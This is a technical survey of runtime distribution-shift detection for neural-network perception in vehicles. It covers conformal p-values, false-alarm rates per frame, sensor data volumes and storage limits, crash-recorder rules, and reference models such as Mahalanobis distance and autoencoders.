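# Detecting distribution shift in learning-enabled components without storing the full sensor history

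## Learning-enabled components and the ways their inputs can change

A learning-enabled component performs perception or control in a physical system, such as a car, aircraft, drone or robot, and its behaviour comes from training data instead of rules written by an engineer. Most are neural networks that turn camera images or other sensor readings into an estimate or a command. They tend to work well on inputs that resemble their training data but can fail badly on inputs that do not, often with no outward sign. Engineers therefore pair the component with a detector, a separate program that compares incoming data with the training data and raises an alarm when the two no longer match.

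A deployed machine rarely has room to store its whole training set or everything its sensors record. The detector therefore uses a reference, a compact stored description of normal data. Many designs add a running summary, a small set of numbers that the detector updates with each input so that it can then discard the input.

### A braking function and two of its failures

In *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, Cai and Koutsoukos (2020) built an emergency braking function in a driving simulator. A camera takes 20 images a second. A neural network estimates the distance to the nearest obstacle ahead from each image, and a controller uses that distance and the car's speed to set the braking force. The car starts about 100 metres behind a stopped car, travelling at 90 to 100 kilometres an hour, and should stop one to three metres short of it.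 They trained the network on 8,160 images with at most light rain, no higher than 20 on the simulator's precipitation scale of 0 to 100. On new images from the same conditions, the network's distance estimates were off by 0.56 metres on average.

In one run the rain grew past that level, the error rose to almost 11 metres, and the car hit the one in front. Rain in this simulator changes only what the camera records, so wet tyres did not contribute to the crash. *Memory-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Learning Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Statistical Guarantees* (Yang, Kaur and colleagues, 2024) reports a second failure of the same function. Every training drive had taken place in daylight and light rain, with a car as the obstacle. When the obstacle was a bicycle instead, the distance estimate was wrong and the car hit the bicycle.

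### Single inputs, lasting changes and operating limits

The training distribution is the probability distribution that the training images came from. An out-of-distribution input is a single image that is unlikely to have come from that distribution, such as an image of a cyclist who appears once. In a distribution shift, such as one caused by weeks of fog, the process that generates the images changes, and the change is visible in many images taken together.

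A component can receive an unfamiliar input without a shift in the overall distribution, and the distribution can shift without any input being unfamiliar. For example, if 5% of the training images show dusk but half of the December images do, each image is familiar even though the mixture is new. A detector that judges images one at a time would pass them all.

The changepoint, the moment at which the distribution changes, is easy to date when the change is abrupt. The survey *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) distinguishes abrupt drift from gradual drift, in which inputs come from both the old and the new distribution for a while, as when fog first arrives in patches. When the change is a steady increase, the choice of changepoint is partly a convention. Cai and Koutsoukos increased the rain little by little and set the changepoint at the frame where its level passed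 20, the heaviest in training, so their reported detection delays depend on that choice.

A system is also approved only for its operational design domain, the set of conditions, such as weather, roads and time of day, for which its makers designed it and argued that it is safe. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, represent the domain and the model's coverage as nested regions. The outermost region holds everything the system could meet in the real world. It contains the operational design domain, which in turn contains the part that the trained model covers, and this part has gaps.

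One example is a traffic-sign reader for the European market. A Chinese sign falls outside its domain. A rare sign that appears in only a few training images belongs to the domain but may lie beyond the model's coverage. A gap within the coverage arises when developers tune training for the best overall score and the model fails to learn a particular sign.

If the makers approved the braking function only for clear weather, a foggy road is outside its domain and the function should not be in use there. If they approved it for fog but the training images include none, the fault is in the training data. The foggy images are the same in both cases, so a detector that compares images cannot distinguish them.

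Real data sets do not nest as neatly as the sets in the York diagram. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, checked 12,212 synthetic images from a public runway-detection data set against a written definition of the domain for landing aircraft. They found that 7,868 images, about 64%, were inside the domain, and removed the rest before training. They also built a separate check that tests the aircraft's position and attitude against fixed limits, such as a roll of at most 10 degrees. Such a check is simple to verify, but it cannot detect that a camera is out of focus, because the aircraft's position and attitude can still be within the limits.

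### Which changes can be seen without labels

Write x for an input and y for the correct answer, or label. In the braking function x is the image and y the true distance. Their joint distribution splits into two factors:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x)

The first factor describes which inputs occur. The second describes which answers are correct for a given input. Tan, Shih and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels*, use this split to sort changes between a time t and the next:

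- Covariate shift (they call it virtual drift): P(x) changes and P(y | x) stays the same.
- Concept change (real drift): P(y | x) changes and P(x) stays the same.
- Mixed drift: both change.

Fog causes covariate shift. It changes the images, but the correct output for a foggy image of a car 40 metres away is still 40 metres. Hodge and colleagues list other causes, including a blurred camera, a sensor mounting that has begun to vibrate, heavier rain than the designers expected, and a car built for American roads but imported to Britain. They also describe label shift, in which P(y) changes while P(x | y) does not. If drivers begin to follow one another more closely, short distances become more common. So do images of nearby cars, which means that P(x) normally changes as well.

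A contrived example illustrates a pure concept change. Suppose that all cars become a tenth smaller in every dimension and that drivers also follow a tenth closer. Apart from the background, the images keep the same distribution, but each now corresponds to a distance a tenth shorter than before. No detector that works from images alone can find this change. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) explains why. Any statistic T(x) that a detector computes is a function of the inputs, so its distribution depends only on P(x) and cannot change unless P(x) does.

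Oda (2026) demonstrates this limit in *What Changed?*, using artificial streams of 20,000 samples with a change in the middle, ten streams for each type of change. One detector, which received only inputs and learned to tell recent ones from older ones, found the covariate shift after about 1,000 samples but missed every concept change. Oda's own monitor, which also uses labels, found the concept changes after about 1,300 samples when labels were available immediately. When labels arrived 1,000 or 2,000 samples late, detection was delayed by the same amount, to 2,300 and 3,300 samples.

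The true distance for each frame isn't available on the road, so a detector for the braking function can usually monitor only P(x), and its alarm is only indirect evidence of an error. A network may estimate distance correctly in fog that was absent from its training data, and it may fail on an ordinary image. Dario and colleagues call a failure on an ordinary image an in-distribution error and include some deliberate attacks among its causes. An alarm therefore means that the evidence from testing no longer covers the current inputs, though the current estimate may still be correct.

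### From an image to an alarm

Raw images are hard to compare because two photographs of the same road taken a moment apart differ in almost every pixel. Most detectors therefore first reduce the image to a feature vector, a short list of numbers that keeps what matters for the comparison. Dario and colleagues used only four numbers: brightness, saturation, entropy and the amount of edges. They fitted a curve to the distribution of each number over the training images. Their detector flags a new image when any of its four numbers falls in an extreme tail, so the reference consists only of the parameters of four curves. This method suits changes in light and weather, but replacing a car with a bicycle might hardly alter any of the four numbers.

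A neural network can supply richer features. If it reduces each frame from the braking camera to a feature vector of 512 four-byte numbers, each vector takes 2,048 bytes. At 20 frames a second, the camera produces about 631 million frames in a year of continuous operation.

The detector next computes a nonconformity score, which is higher the less an input resembles the reference. A simple choice is the average distance from the new feature vector to its nearest neighbours among the training vectors. Cai and Koutsoukos rejected this score for real vehicles because it requires the vehicle to store the training set. The next step works with any score that the detector computes in the same way for every input.

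A score of 7.3 means little by itself, so the detector needs a threshold, and conformal prediction offers a principled way to set one. Engineers hold back some normal inputs, the calibration set, and compute their scores in advance. Cai and Koutsoukos held back 2,040 images. In operation the detector ranks each new score among the stored ones:

conformal p-value = (number of calibration scores at least as high as the new one + 1) / (number of calibration scores + 1)

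If 3 of 99 calibration scores are at least as high as the new score, the p-value is (3 + 1) / (99 + 1) = 0.04, and the detector raises an alarm at a threshold of 0.05. If 49 were at least as high, the p-value would be 0.5 and the detector would not raise an alarm.

If the new input is drawn independently from the same distribution as the calibration inputs, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the joint ranking. The top four places give p-values of 0.04 or less, so a normal input receives such a value 4% of the time, or less often if scores tie. In general, a normal input's p-value is at or below a threshold α with probability at most α, for any score and any distribution. A poor score makes the detector less able to find changes, but the bound on false alarms still holds. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)* (2024) frames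 detection as a statistical test of the hypothesis that the new input came from the training distribution.

The ones added in the formula count the new input itself. According to *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026), they make the guarantee exact for a finite calibration set and rule out a p-value of zero. Cai and Koutsoukos left them out. With 99 calibration scores, their version gives a p-value of zero to any input that scores higher than all of them, which happens to 1 normal input in 100. A threshold of 1 in 1,000 would then produce ten times the intended rate of false alarms. With 2,040 scores, the same flaw appears only at thresholds below about 1 in 2,000.

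The guarantee holds only on average over all the calibration sets that engineers might have collected, but a car carries just one. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) shows that for a fixed set the actual false-alarm rate can exceed the threshold. With 99 calibration scores and a threshold of 0.05, this rate varies from set to set with a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points. Larger calibration sets reduce the variation.

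### Errors, delays and rates per frame

A false alarm is an alarm raised when nothing has changed, and a missed detection is a change that never triggers an alarm. The detection delay is the number of inputs, or the time, between the changepoint and the alarm. Statisticians measure how often false alarms occur with the average run length (ARL), the expected number of inputs before the first alarm when no change ever occurs. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, write it as ARL = E∞[τ], where τ is the number of inputs up to the alarm and ∞ means that the changepoint never arrives. The false-alarm rate is 1/ARL.

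Papers often report error rates per image, which are misleading for a continuous stream. At 20 frames a second, a false-alarm rate of 1% per frame produces 0.01 × 20 × 3,600 = 720 false alarms an hour. If the frames were independent, the average run length would be 100 frames, or five seconds. Rates per test drive can also mislead. The training drives of Yang and colleagues last about 120 frames, or six seconds, and a false-alarm rate of 1% per six-second drive would still produce six false alarms an hour.

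The next table works backwards from a tolerable number of false alarms for the camera to the threshold that each frame would need. The last column follows from a property of the formula that *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (2026) sets out for particle physics. With n calibration scores, p-values lie on a grid from 1/(n + 1) to 1, so a threshold below 1/(n + 1) can never trigger an alarm.

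| False alarms expected | Threshold per frame | Fewest calibration scores |
|---|---|---|
| 720 an hour | 1 in 100 | 99 |
| 1 an hour | 1 in 72,000 | 71,999 |
| 1 a day | 1 in 1,728,000 | 1,727,999 |
| 1 a year | 1 in 630,720,000 | 630,719,999 |

Limiting false alarms to one a year would require a calibration set as large as the year's own data. Neighbouring frames are also nearly identical, so their scores are far from independent. This does not change the expected number of false alarms, but it makes them arrive in bursts. In one normal run by Cai and Koutsoukos, a roadside speed-limit sign lowered the p-values until the car had passed it.

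If frames were independent, a detector with an average run length of one year would have a 63% chance of at least one false alarm within that year. In *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*, Saha and Ramdas (2026) therefore also consider a stricter measure, the probability that a detector ever raises a false alarm.

Instead of judging each frame alone, a detector can accumulate evidence over many frames. Xie and colleagues illustrate this with a stream of random numbers whose mean rises by a tenth of a standard deviation after 500 samples, a change too small to see in a plot. A running sum of the evidence, with an alarm threshold of 2, detects the change 60 samples after it happens. That delay would be two months with daily samples, but it is three seconds for the braking camera. Lowering the threshold to 1 would shorten the delay, but on the same data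 it causes a false alarm at sample 112.

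## Why a system cannot keep all its sensor data

The most direct way to accumulate evidence over many frames would be to record all sensor data and search the whole recording for changes. This is difficult because of the volume of data, the limits of the radio link, the speed and wear of storage, privacy, and the computation needed to search a growing history. Larger disks and better compression help with storage, but searching a longer recording still takes more computation, even if it all fits on an inexpensive disk.

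### Data volume and the radio link

Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *Quantitative Analysis of Storage Requirement for Autonomous Vehicles*, measured the data output of a Lincoln saloon car with seven cameras, three lidars (laser scanners that measure distance) and two satellite-navigation receivers. The sensors and the car's internal network produced about 167 MB a second, whether the car was on country roads, in a city or on a highway. Logging at that rate for 24 hours would take 14.4 TB of storage.

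Few cars drive for 24 hours a day. At the American average of 60.2 minutes a day, which the paper cites, the total would fall to about 0.6 TB a day, or 220 TB a year. But the Lincoln's cameras took only 5 images a second. At the braking camera's 20 images a second, it would produce about 35 TB in 24 hours of driving. Kazhamiaka, Zaharia and Bailis (2021), in *Challenges and Opportunities for Autonomous Vehicle Query Systems*, expect 3 to 6 TB for each hour of driving, mostly from six or more cameras that take at least 30 images a second. Even at 0.6 TB a day, a car would fill a 1 TB disk in two days.

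The next table gives the amounts of data for the braking camera alone. It assumes that the camera has the same resolution as the Lincoln's, 1,920 by 1,200 pixels at one byte per pixel, and that it runs all year.

| What the system keeps from one camera | Size |
|---|---|
| Every raw image for a year | 1,453 TB |
| Every feature vector for a year | 1.29 TB |
| Every feature vector for a day | 3.5 GB |
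| Raw images from the last 20 seconds | 0.92 GB |
| One running average of the feature vectors | 2 KB |

A feature vector is about 1,100 times smaller than its image, so a year of feature vectors fits on one ordinary disk. The raw images take up too much space to keep, but the feature vectors do not, except on microcontrollers and other very small devices.

Mobile networks limit how much of the data a car can upload. Uploading 14.4 TB a day would require a steady 1.3 gigabits a second. Kazhamiaka and colleagues note that 5G should reach 10 gigabits a second in ideal conditions but is much slower in practice. They also calculated that uploading the data and storing it for a year would cost about $1,200 per car at 2021 prices, or $120 million for a fleet of 100,000. This assumes that each car drives an hour a day, and that its video is cut from 30 images a second to 2 and the rest compressed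 tenfold.

A car could upload its data at night over home broadband. The Lincoln's 0.6 TB from an hour of driving would take ten hours at about 130 megabits a second, which some fibre connections can manage. This would serve engineers who want new training data, but a detector that waits for the upload cannot warn anyone during the drive. The braking camera produces only 0.33 megabits of feature vectors a second, so a remote server could run the detector during the drive, except where the car had no signal, such as in a tunnel or on a remote road.

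### Writing speed, wear and privacy

Storage must also write data as fast as the sensors produce it. *AVS* (Wang, He and Shi, 2025), which presents a storage system design for self-driving cars, reports a maximum measured write speed of 107 MB a second for a hard disk, too slow for the Lincoln's 167 MB a second. Solid-state drives are faster, but the recording software can become the bottleneck. The paper attributes dropped frames in standard robotics recorders to their file formats and indexing, which cannot handle several fast sensors at once.

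Solid-state drives also wear out, because each memory cell can be rewritten only a limited number of times. Manufacturers rate a drive by the total amount of data that can be written to it. A drive rated for 600 TB would reach its limit in six weeks at 14.4 TB a day, or in almost three years if the car were driven for an hour a day. If it stored only the braking camera's feature vectors, it would outlast the car. Wear is therefore a much stronger objection to continuous raw logging than to storing features.

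Recordings from many cars could let someone follow individual people, which threatens the privacy of passers-by as well as the cars' owners, as Kazhamiaka and colleagues point out. Lawmakers have limited even small records for this reason. The UN regulation on crash recorders, published on EUR-Lex, excludes the vehicle's identification number, its location, information about the driver, and the date and time of the event from the recorded data. Encryption, strict access rules, and keeping the data inside the car reduce the risk, but a stored recording could still be stolen or subpoenaed. Feature vectors are safer than images but not anonymous, since numbers that distinguish one street scene from another may also identify the street.

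### Computing on a growing history

Suppose the car has a 2 TB disk and keeps every feature vector. A detector could score each new vector by its distance to its nearest neighbours in the full history, but to find them exactly, it has to compare the new vector with every stored one. After t frames it has made about t²/2 comparisons, so doubling the operating time quadruples the total. After a year, each new frame requires 631 million comparisons between vectors of 512 numbers.

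Reading the whole history between frames would take too long. DDR4, a common type of working memory, transfers up to 26 GB a second, according to a comparison in the 2024 measurements of the Lincoln. In the 0.05 seconds between two frames, it can deliver 1.3 GB, or about 635,000 vectors. The camera produces that many in less than nine hours. Even if the car had the 1.3 TB of working memory needed to hold a year of vectors, reading them all once would take 50 seconds. Reading them from the hard disk in the AVS tests, which read 125 MB a second, would take almost three hours.

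Engineers could run the comparison once a night instead of at every frame, but the detection delay could then be as long as a day, and each run would take longer than the one before. A search index can find approximate neighbours without reading every vector, but it needs its own memory, grows with the history, and helps only with scores that depend on near neighbours. Comparing new inputs with a random sample or with the latest week would keep the amount of computation constant, but the detector would then no longer need the rest of the history, so the car could delete it.

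Some statistics never require the history in the first place. If m is the average of the first t − 1 feature vectors and x is the new one, the updated average is

m + (x − m) / t

This calculation takes the same time however long the system has been running. Finding when a change began is harder because any past frame could be the changepoint, although some methods keep summaries for only a subset of frames that grows logarithmically with the length of the history.

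### How far compression goes

AVS is a good test of whether compression is enough, because it treats each type of sensor separately and ran in a real car. A lidar scan is a cloud of points. AVS divides the space around the car into cubes with 20-centimetre edges and replaces the points in each cube with their average position. On 11 recorded drives from KITTI, a public driving data set, this cut the average scan from 122,186 points to 29,909 and the files to 24.4% of their original size. A program that estimates the car's path from the scans had an average error of 1.75 metres with the reduced data, compared with 1.83 metres with the full data. With one-metre cubes, the program failed, and its error rose to about 30 metres.

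For images, AVS looks for near-duplicates, such as the frames a camera takes while the car waits at a traffic light. It shrinks each image to 32 by 32 grey pixels and computes a 64-bit fingerprint of the coarse pattern of light and dark. If the fingerprint hardly differs from that of an earlier frame, AVS drops the new frame. At a cautious setting, this removed 28% of the frames in KITTI's tracking recordings. On the remaining frames, tracking software did slightly better with cars but slightly worse with pedestrians, who are smaller and move less predictably. AVS then compresses the remaining images and scans with standard file formats.

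Wang and colleagues built a prototype of AVS on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small, cheap computer, and connected it to a self-driving car with one camera, one lidar and satellite navigation. New data went to a 100 GB section of a solid-state drive. When the car is idle, for instance overnight, the system can pack older files together and move them to a 1 TB hard disk. The car made one city drive of 11 to 12 minutes on each of three days. An average drive took up 4.0 GB, compared with 33.8 GB for a standard recorder. At that rate, the hard disk would be full after about 47 hours of driving. A private car driven an hour a day would fill it in a little more than six weeks, and a vehicle in continuous operation would fill it in about two days.

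AVS reduces the data by a factor of 8.4, or 88.2%, which is about the same saving as five years earlier. In 2020, *HydraSpace*, by Wang, Liu and Shi, reported a reduction of 88.6% on an indoor robot with six cameras and one lidar, using general-purpose compression programs. The two figures come from different sensors and are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that light, general compression levels off at around a tenth of the raw size. The main advance in AVS is that it compresses the data as fast as the sensors deliver it and makes it searchable afterwards. It returns the first image from a requested period in about 29 milliseconds, so an engineer can look up the seconds around an incident without searching whole drives.

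If the Lincoln with seven cameras compressed its data by the same factor of 8.4, it would still store 1.7 TB a day. Compression by a constant factor delays when the disk fills, but the stored data still grows in proportion to operating time.

Choosing frames by their content can reduce the data far more. Kazhamiaka and colleagues looked for the smallest set of frames in which every pedestrian and vehicle appears at least once. Their algorithm saves a frame when an object that is not in any saved frame is about to leave the view. That frame may also capture several other objects. Combined with tenfold compression, this would reduce 5 TB an hour to between 1.9 and 7.5 GB. A car that drives an hour a day would then accumulate 0.7 to 2.7 TB a year, which it could store. However, the algorithm needs to know when each object enters and leaves the view. In the experiment, this information came from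 the data sets' annotations, but on the road it would have to come from the car's perception network. If the network did not recognise an unfamiliar obstacle, the system would not save a frame for it.

Lossy compression can also remove the evidence that a detector needs. AVS's fingerprints are designed to ignore small changes in lighting, so a frame with slight haze may not count as new. Dropping near-duplicates also changes how often each kind of scene appears in the record. Long waits at traffic lights, for example, almost disappear. A detector that used the pruned stream would need a reference pruned in the same way. The AVS paper lists how to protect rare events from pruning as an open question.

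Heavier compression damages the images. Yao and Atkins (2019), in *The Smart Black Box*, ran an object detector on simulated driving images and treated its output on the raw images as correct. When they saved ordinary frames at half the full JPEG quality, the detector's average precision was 0.68, where 1 means perfect agreement. At a tenth of full quality, it was 0.32.

### Data for detection, investigation and retraining

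AVS and HydraSpace store data for accident investigators, mapmakers, engineers and others to examine later. Detecting a shift requires much less data. The detector needs its reference and a running summary, both of fixed size, and must read them at every frame.

After an alarm or an accident, an investigator has to see whether the obstacle was a bicycle or a bank of fog. An average of feature vectors can't show this, but raw data from a few seconds around the event is usually enough. Retraining also requires raw images, because the network learns from pixels. These images must come from many different occasions, and somebody has to add the correct distances. If engineers later install a network that computes different features, they can't convert the stored feature vectors without the original images.

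A system can run its detector on every frame using a few kilobytes or megabytes of summaries, and keep raw data only from selected moments.

### Ring buffers, crash recorders and the law

A system can save data from before an event only if it was already recording. It does this with a ring buffer, a fixed-size block of memory in which each new item overwrites the oldest. A ring buffer for 400 images holds the last 20 seconds from the braking camera and takes up 0.92 GB. When a trigger occurs, such as an airbag firing, the system copies the buffer to permanent storage and may continue recording for a few seconds.

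Crash recorders in ordinary cars work this way, but they hold readings such as speed, throttle and braking instead of images. In the United States, a 2006 National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) rule requires a recorder to save the last 5 seconds before a crash at 2 readings a second. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2024) raised this to 20 seconds at 10 readings a second, so each quantity will have about 200 readings instead of 10. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026) postponed the change. A quarter of each large manufacturer's new cars with recorders must comply from September 2028, and all of them from September 2031.

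The reasons for the delay show that even a small buffer costs money. A crash can cut the car's electrical power while the readings are still in temporary memory, so the recorder needs capacitors with enough charge to finish copying them to permanent memory. Manufacturers and suppliers told NHTSA that a longer record could require larger capacitors, more permanent memory and a new circuit layout. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety replied that the change needed little more than new software and a small amount of memory. NHTSA sided with the industry on timing and estimated that the slower schedule would save the industry between $36 million and $90 million.

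Automated cars will have to record more. In June 2026, the UN adopted global rules that require each vehicle to have a data storage system for automated driving (UN News, 2026). The regulation is not yet binding. It counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties to the underlying treaty object within six months of being notified. The notice went out no earlier than July 28, so the objection period cannot end before late January 2027 (United Nations, 2026).

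GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, has published summaries of the working papers. According to its *DSSAD guidance document*, the system must log the time of certain events, including each exit from the operational design domain, and save a continuous series of readings around triggers such as collisions. A correction to the draft from April, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would require camera images from 7 seconds before a trigger to 7 seconds after.

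Which events should trigger recording is still disputed. Notes from the UN working group, published on GlobalAutoRegs, show that its members were still discussing in March 2026 whether near misses should count. For heavy vehicles, OICA and CLEPA's *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (2026) argues that sudden deceleration is too sensitive a trigger for records that must be kept for several months. OICA represents vehicle manufacturers and CLEPA their suppliers, and both have an interest in lighter requirements. CLEPA's *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026) warns that retaining too much data would raise cloud storage costs and complicate vehicle design.

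China acted earlier. SESEC's *New Mandatory Standards for Vehicle Cybersecurity* describes a national standard for data storage in automated driving that took effect on January 1, 2026. AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems* (2026) reports that requirements for driver assistance systems, which also cover data recording, take effect on January 1, 2027.

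The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires high-risk AI systems to log events automatically, but it leaves cars to the law on vehicle approval. Like the American and UN vehicle rules, the Act requires a record of events, not a full sensor history.

### Letting the alarm decide what to save

A recorder that saves data only when a crash occurs misses many useful moments. The Smart Black Box of Yao and Atkins therefore gives every frame a value between 0 and 1, with higher values for rarer events. In their simulated highway traffic, an ordinary frame has a value of 0.009, hard braking 0.37, and a conflict, in which another car cuts in dangerously close, 0.72. The recorder groups similar frames into buffers, usually several seconds long, and compresses the less valuable frames more heavily. When its storage is full, it deletes the least valuable buffer, whereas a simple ring buffer would delete the oldest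 data.

A simulated drive of 3 hours and 12 minutes produced more than 115,000 frames, including 541 conflict frames. With 500 MB of storage, the Smart Black Box kept all 541. A recorder that used the same compression but always deleted the oldest data kept 113. The Smart Black Box kept slightly fewer frames of hard braking than the other recorder did, 1,599 against 1,719, because it gave priority to more valuable events.

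The experiment assumed perfect knowledge of where every nearby car was. On a desktop computer, the calculation that sets the compression took 0.9 seconds per buffer on average but almost 25 seconds in the worst case, so the paper recommends a simpler version for vehicles. More fundamentally, engineers must list the valuable events in advance. Fog was not on the list, so the recorder would treat a drive into fog as ordinary and compress the images heavily.

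A distribution-shift detector can fill this gap, since it responds to unfamiliar inputs whether or not anyone has listed them. Its alarm can also trigger the copying of the ring buffer and the frames that follow to permanent storage, so that raw data are available to investigate the alarm. If the braking system saves 7 seconds on either side of an alarm, each event takes up 645 MB without compression.

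The rate of false alarms determines how much storage the system needs. One false alarm a day would use 235 GB a year, and one an hour would use 5.7 TB a year. A 1% false alarm rate per frame would produce 720 false alarms an hour. If those alarms were evenly spaced, the saved periods would overlap and the system would record everything.

The buffer must also be longer than the detection delay, or the start of the change will be gone when the alarm comes. This is easy when the delay is a few seconds, but if a lens becomes dirty over several weeks, the buffer will contain only images from the dirty lens by the time of the alarm. To keep earlier images for comparison, the system can save one randomly chosen image every hour, which takes about 20 GB a year without compression. Engineers can also search these images for changes that never raised an alarm. When they retrain the network, they can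 add the hourly images to the alarm recordings so that the new training data include ordinary scenes as well as unusual ones.

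## Scoring a single input against a compact record of the training data

Before a car goes on sale, its engineers have the complete training set. They can spend hours processing it and then store only the result in the car, as a reference that the detector uses at every frame. Detectors built this way need the training data only once, before deployment.

The simplest reference would store the feature vector of every training image. For the 8,160 images in the braking experiment, the vectors would need only 17 MB, compared with 19 GB for the raw images at the Lincoln's resolution. Training sets for real cars are far larger. Ten million images would produce 20 GB of vectors, and a computer can read only about 635,000 of them from ordinary working memory in the 0.05 seconds between frames. A smaller reference has to omit some of this information, and the choice of what to omit determines which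 unfamiliar inputs the detector misses.

### A mean and a covariance matrix

One common reference consists of the average feature vector, μ, and the covariance matrix, Σ, which records how much each feature varies and how each pair of features varies together. The nonconformity score is the Mahalanobis distance:

d(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

The Mahalanobis distance is the distance from the average, measured in units of the normal variation in that direction. Suppose two features each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, so they normally rise and fall together. A vector that is 2 units above average in both has a distance of 2.1. A vector that is 2 units above average in one and 2 below in the other has a distance of 8.9, although each feature is still only 2 units from its average.

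Engineers can compute μ and Σ in one pass through the training set. For each image, a program adds the feature vector to one running total and the products of all pairs of features to another, and can then discard the image. With 512 features, Σ has 131,328 different entries, so μ and Σ together take up about 0.53 MB, regardless of the number of training images. Scoring a frame takes roughly 260,000 multiplications, far fewer than an image network needs. The squared distance averages 512 over the training images, so a score near 23, the approximate square root of 512, is normal.

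This score is weak because it treats the training data as a single cluster. If half of the training images show noon and half show midnight, the average lies between them, where there are no images. A dusk image near this average would get a very low score, even though the training data contains no dusk images.

### Autoencoders and the braking function

Cai and Koutsoukos stored the reference for the braking function in the weights of an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers, the latent code, and then rebuilds the image from that code. The size of the network does not depend on the number of training images. The network learns to rebuild images like those in its training set, so a large reconstruction error, the difference between the original and rebuilt images, suggests an unfamiliar input. Richter and Roy had already used this error in 2017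 to help mobile robots navigate safely, judging each input separately. Cai and Koutsoukos added conformal p-values and combined the evidence from several frames.

The first detector uses a variational autoencoder (VAE), which assigns each image a range of possible codes instead of a single one. For every frame, the detector draws N codes from this range, rebuilds an image from each, and scores each rebuilt image by its squared difference from the original. It ranks each score among the calibration scores to get a p-value, combines the N p-values into one measure of evidence, and accumulates that measure over successive frames.

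The second detector uses deep support vector data description (SVDD). Training pushes the network's outputs for all normal images towards one fixed point, and a new image's score is the squared distance between its output and that point. The method needs only the encoder half of an autoencoder and one calculation per frame. The detector then combines the p-values of the last N frames.

Both detectors were tested on 200 simulated drives. Rain stayed within the training range in 108 of them and exceeded it in the other 92. The table shows settings that produced no false alarms and no missed detections. Times are medians measured on a desktop computer with a graphics card.

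| Detector | Average delay | Time per frame |
|---|---|---|
| VAE, 5 rebuilt images | 19.8 frames | 19 ms |
| VAE, 10 rebuilt images | 18.7 frames | 37 ms |
| VAE, 20 rebuilt images | 18.5 frames | 75 ms |
| SVDD, last 20 frames | 13.3 frames | 2.2 ms |

Rebuilding 20 images instead of 5 shortens the detection delay by little more than one frame but takes four times as long. At 75 ms, it is too slow for a camera that delivers an image every 50 ms. The SVDD detector runs faster than the braking network, which takes 3.9 ms. The SVDD detector's delay is 13.3 frames, or two thirds of a second, during which a car travelling at 95 kilometres an hour covers about 18 metres. These results are for a tuned detector, because Cai and Koutsoukos chose the alarm thresholds by searching for settings with a delay below 25 frames.

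In another experiment, an attacker painted black lines on a simulated road to mislead the network steering a car. The detectors raised an alarm in all 105 runs, but the car crashed in only 69. In the other 36, the images were unfamiliar but the car got round the corner. Cai and Koutsoukos left open how a detector could tell from the images alone whether the car would crash.

### Which differences matter to the braking estimate

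A plain reconstruction error counts every pixel equally. If the autoencoder reconstructs a road sign badly, the error raises the score as much as an equally large error on the car ahead, although the sign has little bearing on the distance estimate. *Detection of Dataset Shifts in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Cai, Ozdagli and Koutsoukos, 2021) therefore multiplies each pixel's squared error by its relevance, a measure of how much that pixel contributed to the estimated distance. The method computes relevance by tracing the distance-estimating network's output backwards through its layers, which added about 5.5 ms per frame.

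They trained one network both to estimate the distance and to rebuild the image, using 15,920 images, and calibrated it on another 3,980. Then they tested three changes:

- In 50 drives through heavy rain, both versions of the score detected every change.
- In 50 drives past a lead car of twice the normal size, both again detected every change.
- When the training images included no distances between 15 and 45 metres, the plain score missed 11 to 14 of 50 drives, depending on the settings. The weighted score missed 2 or 3.

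The weighted score gave better detection in the last test, but it also raised 3 or 4 false alarms on 50 normal drives, while the plain score raised none. Near the end of a normal drive the lead car fills much of the image, so more pixels become relevant and the weighted score rises. A reference can also record gaps in the training data only indirectly. An image of a car 30 metres away looks much like images of cars at 14 and 46 metres, so an autoencoder may rebuild it well even if the training data lacks that distance.

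Another option is to skip the rebuilding and examine the latent code. A VAE's training pulls its codes towards a standard bell curve. For a code whose numbers have means m and standard deviations s, the divergence from that curve is

½ Σ (m² + s² − 1 − ln s²)

where the sum runs over all numbers in the code. A high value means that the image produces an unusual code. Sundar and colleagues used this score with a β-VAE, a variant that puts more weight on keeping the codes close to the bell curve. A detector of this type needs no decoder on the car, but it can miss anything that the code fails to represent.

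### Cluster centres and real prototypes

A few hundred representative points can describe several separate groups of normal images, such as those taken at noon and at midnight, which a single average cannot. The standard k-means method starts with a chosen number of centres, assigns each training vector to its nearest centre, moves every centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats until the result barely changes. A new vector's score is its distance to the nearest centre. Sixty-four centres take up 131 KB in the running example. Programs often shorten the feature vectors first with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps only the directions in which the training data vary most.

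Averaging works well enough for feature vectors but not for images, because the average of two photographs is a blur that resembles neither. Yang and colleagues therefore keep actual training images as prototypes, which they call memories. They choose these memories in the following steps.

**Measuring the distance between two images.** They use the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares small windows of two images instead of single pixels. For two windows with average brightness a and b, standard deviations s and t, and covariance v, the index is the product of two factors:

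(2ab + c₁) / (a² + b² + c₁) and (2v + c₂) / (s² + t² + c₂)

The small constants c₁ and c₂ prevent division by values near zero. Without them, a rise in average brightness from 100 to 120 lowers the first factor from 1 to 0.98, and fog that halves the contrast without moving anything lowers the second to 0.8. So the measure is fairly tolerant of lighting but sensitive to lost contrast and changed shapes. Yang and colleagues use a modified version that is a true distance, which means the direct distance between two images is never longer than the distance through a third.

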